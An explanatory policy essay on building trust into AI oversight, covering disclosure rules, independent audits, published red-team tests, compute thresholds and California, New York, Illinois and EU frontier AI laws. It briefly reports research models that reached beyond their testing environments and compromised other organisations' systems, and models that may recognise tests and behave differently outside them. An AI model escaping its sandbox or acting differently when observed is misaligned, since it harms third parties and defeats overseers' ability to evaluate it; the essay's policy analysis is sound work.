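# Disclosure Thresholds, Independently Funded Audits and Published Adversarial Tests as Grounds for Trust in AI Oversight

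## What does it mean to build trust into AI oversight?

AI oversight means checking, from outside an AI company, whether its most capable models are safe and whether the company manages their risks as it has promised. Regulators, auditors, academic researchers, journalists and business customers all do some of this work. It is difficult for all of them because the developer (the company that trains a model) holds most of the evidence about the model's risks and publishes its own assessment of that evidence.

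In *Who checks what AI can do?*, a 2026 article in *Science*, Holz describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that some of their research models had reached beyond their intended testing environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but writes that people outside them had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

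The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Lawmakers often identify them by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Compute only approximates what a model can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the frontier by performance, as all systems no more than a year behind the best, because capabilities bear more directly on risk.

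Most large developers publish a safety framework, which explains how they identify, test for and limit severe risks. They test with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Some evaluations are adversarial, such as red teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make the model or its safeguards fail. A developer can run all of these tests on its own model, interpret the results and choose which ones to publish. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders rarely learn the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. The people who judge whether a model is safe enough to release also work for the company that wants to release it. Even if they are honest, a close-knit team under a deadline can talk itself out of its doubts.

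Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recall that ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Tobacco companies confirmed the harms of smoking in private research and paid to create public doubt about them. Bommasani and colleagues cite these cases because the companies knew more about the risks than anyone else, and nobody outside could check what they said. They do not suggest that AI developers share these companies' motives.

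### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is something a person gives, as when a patient trusts a surgeon, while trustworthiness is the surgeon's own honesty, competence and reliability in the matter at hand. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long based her public arguments about trust on this distinction. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, drawn from that year's BBC Reith Lectures, began with Confucius's advice that a ruler should give up weapons first, then food, and guard trust to the end. But in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 talk to a symposium on auditing, O'Neill argued that trust is valuable to the person who gives it only if that person has placed it well, and that forms of audit that encourage trust in the untrustworthy are not worth having.

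This is why O'Neill sees little use in opinion polls about trust. In a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll, 90 percent of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18 percent said so of journalists. Such figures don't help anyone decide which doctor to believe, and both trust and mistrust can be misplaced. Professional investors handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and parents who mistrusted the MMR vaccine exposed their children to measles. By the same reasoning, a survey showing high public trust in an AI developer is no evidence that the developer's models are safe.

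Direct evidence of trustworthiness is hard to get, since untrustworthy people have reason to hide it. Societies therefore rely on indirect evidence from systems of accountability, such as audits, professional codes and rules on conflicts of interest. O'Neill argues that these systems should encourage good conduct by identifying and punishing bad conduct, and should give non-experts evidence they can use to decide whom to believe. A system can serve one of these purposes without serving the other. For example, a consent form may protect a hospital from liability, but it gives a patient who cannot understand it no reason to trust the doctor, even if the doctor is trustworthy. O'Neill thinks such failures help explain why polls generally recorded falling public trust over two or three decades in which accountability systems became more elaborate. This explanation is plausible but not established,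 and O'Neill was astonished at how few researchers had looked into it.

On this view, building trust into AI oversight means giving outsiders good reasons to believe accurate safety claims and doubt inaccurate ones. If an audit exposes a false claim and the developer loses public confidence as a result, the audit has worked.

### Reputation, personal ties and rules

A developer's reputation is one reason to believe its claims, but only to the extent that somebody will notice a false one. To use invented figures, suppose a developer would gain $50 million by overstating a model's safety and lose $1 billion if the truth came out. With a 1 percent chance of discovery, the expected loss is $10 million, so the overstatement is still profitable. With a 20 percent chance, the expected loss rises to $200 million, which is more than the gain. Even a very valuable reputation may therefore deter little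 as long as the evidence stays inside the company. Developers can also lower their own standards in the open. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covered an outside review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols.

Personal ties are another basis for confidence. Evaluators and developers often know one another well, and a company may give access more readily to people it knows. But outsiders cannot share this confidence, and may see the same ties as grounds for suspicion. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes a dispute over METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, after it investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the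 board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended and that it takes no money from frontier developers. Both facts matter, but neither can show an outsider whether the investigation was sound. Critics and defenders argued about the people involved because they could not inspect the work.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) observes that airline passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around it, not because of its publicity about safety. These arrangements can fail, and the same passage notes recent airline crashes, but they give a passenger who has never met an engineer or an inspector some reason to board. Rules that make false claims detectable and penalise them would give the users of AI a similar reason. Voluntary good conduct cannot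 do this because it depends on the companies' continued willingness. Henry Papadatos, who directs the organisation SaferAI, told Curi that what the companies are doing is good but rests on their goodwill.

### From verifiable claims to "trust but verify"

The 2020 report grew out of a workshop in April 2019, by which time dozens of AI organisations had published ethical principles that outsiders could not hold them to. Brundage and colleagues proposed to replace general principles with verifiable claims, which they defined as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear". "We tested this model for a month and it failed every task on this list" meets that definition, unlike "We take safety seriously". Their ten recommendations ranged from secure hardware to the precise measurement of computing power. Two bear directly on oversight: a task force to work out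 how to conduct and fund outside audits, and wider use of red teaming, with developers sharing their methods. They acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified and that verification alone will not make a developer behave responsibly, so governments and standards bodies still have to set the incentives.

Five years later, in June 2025, the final version of the California report recommended an approach it summarized as "trust but verify". Governor Gavin Newsom had requested the report in September 2024. Under this approach, policymakers would rely on developers' expertise about their own technology while making sure that others could independently validate their claims. Bommasani and colleagues gave two reasons why publication would not be enough. A company can distort public understanding even when evidence is available, as the tobacco industry did. A developer can also disclose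 only what it knows, which leaves out a good deal when the technology is new and changing fast.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a follow-up with Scott Singer as lead writer, traces the phrase into California's frontier AI law, which inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The follow-up's list of contributors also shows how small the field is. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 report, has since moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the follow-up, has moved to OpenAI. Any scheme that depended on experts with no connection to the industry would soon run out of them.

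### One claim, three checks

Disclosure, audits and published adversarial tests each give outsiders a different reason to believe a developer's claims. Nobody could refute the claim "this model gives no meaningful help with a severe cyberattack", because a developer can stretch "meaningful" and "severe" to fit whatever happens. Google was more precise in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Bommasani and colleagues quote. It defined a critical level of capability as significant help with high-impact attacks that reduces their overall cost or resources by a factor of ten or more. Google added that the model had passed an early-warning threshold, so a revision within months might reach the critical level.

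With that definition, readers can start to argue about where the threshold should be. An attack that costs $1 million without the model would have to cost $100,000 or less with it to meet the threshold. A model that cut the cost to $200,000 would stay below the threshold, though many people would call an 80 percent saving meaningful help.

Disclosure puts the claim on record in a form that allows this sort of argument. A useful disclosure states which version of the model the claim covers, what limit it sets, and what tests the developer ran. Governments can require disclosure from every developer whose training compute exceeds a set amount, known as a compute threshold, so that the least forthcoming company cannot stay silent. Without disclosure, an auditor might still check what the company says in private, but the public would not know what the auditor had confirmed. After an attack, the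 developer could say it had meant something narrower. Vague disclosure allows much the same excuse. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that developers' safety frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

Suppose the developer reports that its model completed 2 of 40 simulated attacks. The figure could be accurate but misleading if the testers gave the model ten minutes per task where a real attacker would give it a week, or if they tested an earlier version than the one on sale. In an audit, an outside party uses non-public information to check a developer's safety claims and practices against stated criteria. The auditor can ask for the full records and find out whether the test had either problem.

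The auditor can also examine models that the public cannot use. Brundage and colleagues (2026) note that developers may use powerful systems only internally, or give selected customers versions with fewer safeguards. This matters a great deal for the cyberattack claim. According to Ziosi, AI models had already found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities by November 2026. A frontier developer may therefore be able to claim only that its safeguards keep ordinary users from getting such help. Someone then has to check who can use the model without those safeguards, and if there were no audits, nobody outside the company would do so.

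A METR review shows what private evidence can add, though it concerned a different danger. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) examined that argument using non-public material and, in the original version of its review, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This finding does not mean that the risk was high, but it gave readers of Anthropic's report an informed second opinion.

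Audits have their own weaknesses, beginning with auditors who depend on the audited firm for income. Access also doesn't guarantee that an auditor will learn anything, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, while doubts persist about both the science and the field's independence. Even with a good audit, the public has to take the auditor's word instead of the developer's.

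A published adversarial test reduces that dependence. The testers release enough of their tasks, procedure and scoring for outsiders to repeat the test, find fault with it or try a different attack. Outsiders have an advantage in testing the cyberattack claim because the developer has asserted that something will not happen, so one well-documented case in which the model cuts the cost of a serious attack tenfold would refute it. Failed attempts support the claim only to the extent that the people who made them were skilled, persistent and well equipped. Without published tests, attacks that neither the developer nor the auditor had thought of would go untried by anyone who intended to report them.

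Inviting outside testers is much weaker than this. OpenAI describes three ways it works with them: independent evaluations in areas such as cybersecurity, reviews of its own testing methods, and direct probing of the model by subject experts. It hopes the work will validate its safety claims and guard against blind spots, and it may well do so, but the company chooses whom to invite. Uninvited testers have had a harder time. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to independent researchers who test its models, and that company policies often discouraged them. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) also describes evaluators struggling to work out how a model that recognises a test would behave outside one.

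Suppose an outsider gets the model to do most of the work of a serious attack. The developer strengthens its safeguards and announces that the problem is solved. The outsider can rerun the published prompts and see that they now fail, but can't tell whether the developer has removed the weakness or only blocked those prompts. Someone has to investigate inside the company to find out.

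## Which developers does a compute threshold catch?

A disclosure law has to identify the developers it covers before anyone knows how dangerous their next models will be. Training compute can be used for this because developers plan large training runs months ahead, and the budget for chips and electricity largely determines the number of operations. A developer can therefore tell before training begins whether a model will exceed the legal threshold. Because the same threshold applies to every developer, regulators also don't have to decide which ones deserve suspicion.

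Large training runs are also hard to hide. They occupy tens of thousands of chips in buildings that need their own power supply, and Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, tracks AI data centres through satellite images and permit records. This evidence can show that a developer could train a very large model, but not whether the chips are being used to train one or to answer customers' questions, so the exact amount of computation used in training still has to come from the developer.

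Compute only approximates capability, but Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats it as a useful proxy because models trained with more compute tend to score higher on standard tests. Using compute to identify dangerous models also assumes that more capable models are more dangerous.

### Counting the operations

A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from tokens, the words and word fragments in its training text. For a standard model, a simple formula gives the training compute:

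C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

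6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI gives the same figure in its list of the largest models. The figure is almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and well under half of California's threshold of 10²⁶.

Anyone who knows the hardware can also check the result by multiplying the number of chips by their useful speed and the length of the run. In a hypothetical run, 20,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks and 10²⁶ in about five months.

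For mixture-of-experts models, which divide their parameters into groups and use only a few groups for each token, N should include only the parameters used per token. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 10²⁴, below both thresholds. Counting all trillion parameters would give 1.2 × 10²⁶ and wrongly place the model above both.

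After the main training run, developers usually fine-tune the model on a narrower set of examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. California counts the computation used in both, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted. A model that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations in its main run and 3 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning would therefore total 1.1 × 10²⁶ and cross California's threshold. Outsiders find the reinforcement learning total harder to estimate, because the model generates much of its own practice material and developers seldom publish how much.

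The EU gives companies that fine-tune somebody else's model only light transparency duties, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by covering fine-tuned models starting at 10²⁵ operations and $10 million in computing costs, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

### Where the lines are

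| Law | Compute line | Further test | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ for the main safety duties; 10²³ for basic documentation | None, but officials can designate smaller models | Enacted in 2024 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the heavier duties | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Same as California | Amended version takes effect January 1, 2027 |
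| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Same as California | Enacted in 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | None | Issued in 2023, revoked in 2025 |

The American figure of 10²⁶ comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which used it to decide which developers had to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the Illinois bill uses the same figure, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* compares the three state laws in detail.

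California's law closes some loopholes. It counts integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer gains nothing by changing the type of arithmetic. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues also note in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that the revenue test includes a developer's affiliates. A rich company therefore can't avoid the heavier duties by training its models in a small subsidiary. But legislators loosened the revenue test before enactment, raising the threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly (2025).

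As first signed, New York's law defined a large developer by its spending, with a minimum of $100 million in total computing costs. It also covered some much cheaper models, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra. Governor Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations without enough specificity. On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that brought the law into line with California's, as described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue test.

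### How many models and developers?

Epoch AI's list, which stops in mid-2025, contains 33 publicly disclosed models above 10²⁵ FLOP from twelve developers, including OpenAI, Google, ByteDance, Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. In May 2026, CSIS, also using Epoch AI's data, counted three models above 10²⁶ (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, for a total of about eighteen, far fewer than 33.

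The counts disagree partly because developers often keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵, below the Californian line, while CSIS places it above. Where Epoch AI lacks better information, it estimates compute from a model's test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If its figure for GPT-4.5 were too low by that factor, the true figure would be 1.4 × 10²⁶, above the line. Epoch AI also names 22 models that it believes are under 10²⁵ but cannot be sure about.

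A developer knows its own compute figure, so this uncertainty need not be a problem for a company that wants to comply. But if a developer published nothing and said that its model fell just short of the threshold, outsiders would have trouble proving otherwise.

Forecasts help fill the gap since mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. If the number grew steadily from Epoch AI's count of 33 to that range, there would be roughly 55 to 85 models in December 2026, although the two counts may use different rules. For 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI projected in 2025 that there would be about 30 notable models by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 across its slower and faster scenarios, and more than 200 by 2030.

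The number of developers is much smaller. CSIS could name only two above 10²⁶, xAI and OpenAI. Epoch AI's list adds Anthropic, based on a speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4. Most of the other companies on the list had the resources to cross that threshold too. A fair guess is therefore that California's threshold catches between three and a dozen developers, most of which have enough revenue to meet the revenue test as well.

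As training compute grows, California's threshold, which is meant for frontier models, will also cover more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold in about 17 months. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives an outsider's estimate of around 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for the largest models of 2026. If that is roughly right, a model can cross California's threshold with less than a tenth of the compute used for the most advanced models.

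### What the count leaves out

A fixed threshold can also miss dangerous models, because the compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time. Cravath (2026) argues that new designs are making FLOP thresholds less relevant to regulators' goals. Suppose the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year. A capability that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in early 2025 would take 1.3 × 10²⁵ in early 2027, far below California's threshold, and would fall below the European one within another year. Even now, the most capable model is not necessarily the one trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 broke the trend towards ever-larger training runs.

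This is the best supported of the objections, and even people who want thresholds accept it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, think progress is probably fast enough for a newly trained model below 10²⁵ to beat larger models that are several months older. They favour strict regulation and have advised one of the bill's sponsors, so they have no obvious motive to exaggerate the weakness of its threshold.

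Distillation makes the problem worse. A developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, and the small model may pick up much of the large one's ability. The small model's compute count doesn't include the operations used to train the large one. The first version of New York's bill addressed this by covering distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train, but the legislature dropped the provision. CSIS notes that a rule about distillation would miss any small, powerful models that other techniques could produce.

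A third gap is that the threshold does not count the computation a model uses to answer questions. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, and their results improve when the operator pays for more reasoning. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters that writes a million tokens on one problem performs 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. When Epoch AI compiled its list, it could not infer the training compute of OpenAI's o1 from test scores, because the extra computation at run time had raised them. A law that assumes a fixed relation between training compute and ability has the same problem.

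Compute thresholds may miss dangerous specialised models. In vetoing SB 1047, Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. Epoch AI's search lends this some support, as it found no models above 10²⁵ in biology, audio or game-playing. The search did not assess whether any existing biology model is dangerous, but it suggests that a dangerous one would fall below the thresholds that trigger the main safety duties, 10²⁵ in Europe and 10²⁶ in the American states. Lowering the thresholds would not fix this, because these laws apply to general-purpose or foundation models, which developers train for a wide range of tasks.

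Compute thresholds work better for models that developers never release. A test based on sales or users would miss a model that a company kept for its own staff, but training compute is the same whether or not the model is released. Under *SB 53*, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But unreleased models are hard to detect. Epoch AI can list only the models it knows about, so a regulator has little to compare with a developer's own account of what it has trained.

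### A first filter

Defenders of thresholds mostly reply that compute should be only the first step in deciding which developers to cover. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) advised California that different AI risks call for different rules about whom to include. According to a summary published by LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, they recommended compute as "an excellent initial filter" and capability evaluations as a particularly promising complement. They also recommended exemptions, several tiers of duties, and an official with the expertise to keep the definition current.

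A compute threshold can catch developers it shouldn't and miss dangerous models that used too little compute to reach it. Exemptions and revenue tests correct only the first error. New York's original law, for instance, excluded accredited universities doing academic research. Correcting the second error requires a power to add models, and the laws differ on this. The EU's AI Office can directly designate a model below 10²⁵ floating-point operations. In California, the Department of Technology recommends updates to the law each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

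California considered and abandoned a middle course, according to CSIS. The attorney general would have reported to the legislature if smaller developers began to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, but covering them would have required a new law. This slower procedure has a democratic advantage, since elected representatives decide who bears new duties, but it is poorly suited to a technology whose costs can fall by a large factor in one legislative session. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify*, the follow-up to the California report with Scott Singer as lead writer, still listed which companies to cover among the choices open to the state.

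### Other ways to choose developers

A capability test would measure something closer to the danger. One version is Brundage and colleagues' definition of the frontier as performance within a year of the best, which moves automatically as the field advances. But such a test is circular, because somebody must test the model to find out whether the law requires testing it. The developer would usually run that first test and would have a reason not to try very hard. Compute works better as a trigger because the developer cannot lower the figure by testing the model's abilities poorly.

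Revenue is easy to verify from accounts and shows who can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of risk. A company could raise several billion dollars and train an enormous model without having any sales. In California it would still be a frontier developer with some duties, but not the heavier ones.

A threshold based on research spending can catch a developer that a compute threshold misses. A June 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment criticised rules that attach to particular models or uses and argued for regulating the company as a whole. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold. According to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, it covers any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. CSIS suspects that the lower figure was aimed at DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with a reported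 cost of $6 million, although its full development cost seems to have been much higher. Cost figures are open to dispute in a way that operation counts are not, because a developer can decide which failed experiments and whose salaries belong to which model.

SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced in California on December 8, 2026, applies to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past twelve months, including staff pay, and have trained at least one model above 10²⁵. The bill is chiefly meant to slow AI development, so companies have a lot to gain from avoiding its threshold, and Lifland and colleagues doubt that it can withstand their efforts. As they read the bill, only spending on models above 10²⁵ counts towards the $1 billion, so a developer could drop out of the category by shifting its research to smaller models. It could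 also leave some of the research to startups that use its models. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for models below 10²⁵.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

A federal threshold could replace all the state ones. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for regulating advanced AI that would cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations if they also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company with no sales would therefore be covered if it spent enough on research and development. Anthropic proposed that a government agency review the criteria every year, and acknowledged that a capability threshold might become necessary as dangerous models became cheaper to train.

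On October 16 Politico revealed that Anthropic had been circulating a confidential draft bill in Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represents the framework's proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The next day David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, attacked the bill's compute threshold. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10²⁵ was still the frontier and predicted that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He allowed that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

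Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) summarises his argument that leading models now use about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that compliance costs a large company can absorb may hurt a small one. Such rules could also protect Anthropic, itself a large company, from competitors.

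The cost figures support the first half of this argument. SB 1047 paired 10²⁵ operations with a cost of $10 million. Epoch AI's entry for Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimates 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations and quotes Amodei as saying the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Many startups can raise that much, and the price is falling. If compute were the only test, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover them.

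The framework, however, has a second test, which would exempt a startup with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget, however large its models. If the bill follows the framework, as the spokesperson's statement implies, Sacks's objection applies only to startups that grow into very large companies, and it is harder to argue that those companies cannot afford to publish safety documents. Raising the compute threshold to 10²⁶ would spare some developers, but it would also exempt more of the models trained with relatively little compute that worry Lifland and colleagues, who regard even 10²⁵ as too high. With a firm revenue or spending test in place, a low compute threshold does less harm than a high one.

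Safety advocates attacked the draft for other reasons, and Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as on the defensive. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that the draft would make dangerous models very hard to block while overriding the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The override would leave 10²⁵ as the threshold for the whole country, with no stricter rule in force. Hashim also notes that the draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards as the technology changed. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the language on state laws.

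### Open-weight and foreign developers

On paper, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world. The EU's rules also apply to companies that market their models there, wherever they are based.

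Epoch AI's list includes models from ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu in China, Mistral in France, and Aramco. All of these models are above the European threshold of 10²⁵, and all those with estimates are below the American threshold of 10²⁶. So in mid-2025 the European threshold caught several developers from outside the United States, while the American one apparently caught none. No DeepSeek model is on the list. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-V2's training compute at 1.0 × 10²⁴, a tenth of the European threshold. Some foreign developers have probably crossed 10²⁶ since then, but efficient training lets them get closer to the frontier before they reach that threshold.

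California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which a company with offices, customers or bank accounts in the United States has good reason to take seriously. A foreign company with none of these could ignore the penalty unless a court in its own country agreed to enforce it.

Open-weight models are even harder to regulate, because anyone can download their parameter values and nobody can recall the copies. The laws don't exempt open models, so Meta has the same duties for an open model above the threshold as for a closed one. But if a Chinese developer with no American business published a model above the 10²⁶ threshold and disclosed nothing, American cloud companies could still offer it to their customers. California and New York could not require the missing documents from those companies, because both laws put duties only on the developers of frontier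 models. SB 1047 would have placed some duties on companies that supply computing power, mainly to identify customers training large models, but these would not have reached a developer that trained its model on its own chips in China.

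## What must developers disclose, and does it tell outsiders anything?

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the large developers it covers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. The law does not limit what a model may be able to do or require official approval before release. California relies on the developers' own promises and a small set of reports, some of which only officials may read.

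### Promises that become binding

The Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that a safety framework must cover. They include the thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, the security of unreleased models and the use of outside assessors.

All of this concerns catastrophic risk, which the Act defines narrowly. A model must be foreseeably able to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

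The developer must describe how it "approaches" each subject, but the Act sets no standard for the approach itself. A company could write that it seldom uses outside assessors and still comply. If it promises outside testing before every release and skips it once, however, it has broken the law.

A developer may also weaken its promises, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Suppose a framework treats a tenfold cut in the cost of a cyberattack as critical, as Google's definition did, and the company raises the figure to a hundredfold. The company could work under the looser rule for a month before anyone outside knew. Outsiders would then have both versions and a stated reason to criticise, which is more than they get when a company drops a voluntary commitment without telling anyone.

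### The report at release

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or substantially modifies an existing one. The report must include at least the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Most customers could find these facts on a product page. The report doesn't have to state the training compute, although that figure brings the model under the Act.

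Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. They can put everything in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a model.

How much outsiders learn depends on what counts as a summary. The developer of the model that completed 2 of 40 simulated attacks could publish that result with the time allowed for each task and the version tested. It could also write that testing found no capability above its threshold. Both are summaries, but only the first would let a reader notice that ten minutes per task was too short.

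Developers may redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information removed and explain why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Officials do not review the redactions before publication.

The ban on false statements may matter more than any of the required documents. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. The ban isn't limited to the required documents, so it could reach a blog post or an interview. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so the state would usually need evidence from inside the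 company to prove a violation.

### What only officials see

The Act requires a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to others. A large developer must instead send risk summaries for models that only its own staff use to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

The same office receives reports of critical safety incidents. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can file incident reports too.

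All of these reports are exempt from California's public records law. The legislature reasoned that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to keep an unrepaired weakness secret for a few weeks, but the exemption has no end date. Starting on January 1, 2027, the public will get a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. The Act covers perhaps three to a dozen developers, so the office may struggle to usefully describe a serious incident without revealing which developer was involved.

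### Employees who speak up

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the Act provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. If so, it matters a great deal which employees can safely send a tip.

The Act protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports each quarter with officers and directors, except those the employee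 has accused. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show only that speaking up contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action even if the employee had not spoken up.

These protections are strong but cover a small group. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees, such as engineers outside the safety team, who report a violation of SB 53. But because the Act sets no safety standard of its own, a reckless practice may be legal as long as the company's framework allows it. A safety researcher could report that practice under the Act's protection, but an engineer outside the safety team could not. The Act protects neither of them if they go to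 the press.

### New York, Illinois and Europe

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks from 2028 | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| Public sees | Framework, transparency report | Same | Same, plus redacted audit report | Summaries, where needed for safety |
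| Only officials see | Incident reports, internal-use summaries | Same | Same | Full frameworks, model reports, incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | Same as New York | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Risk staff | No provision | Risk staff | General EU directive |
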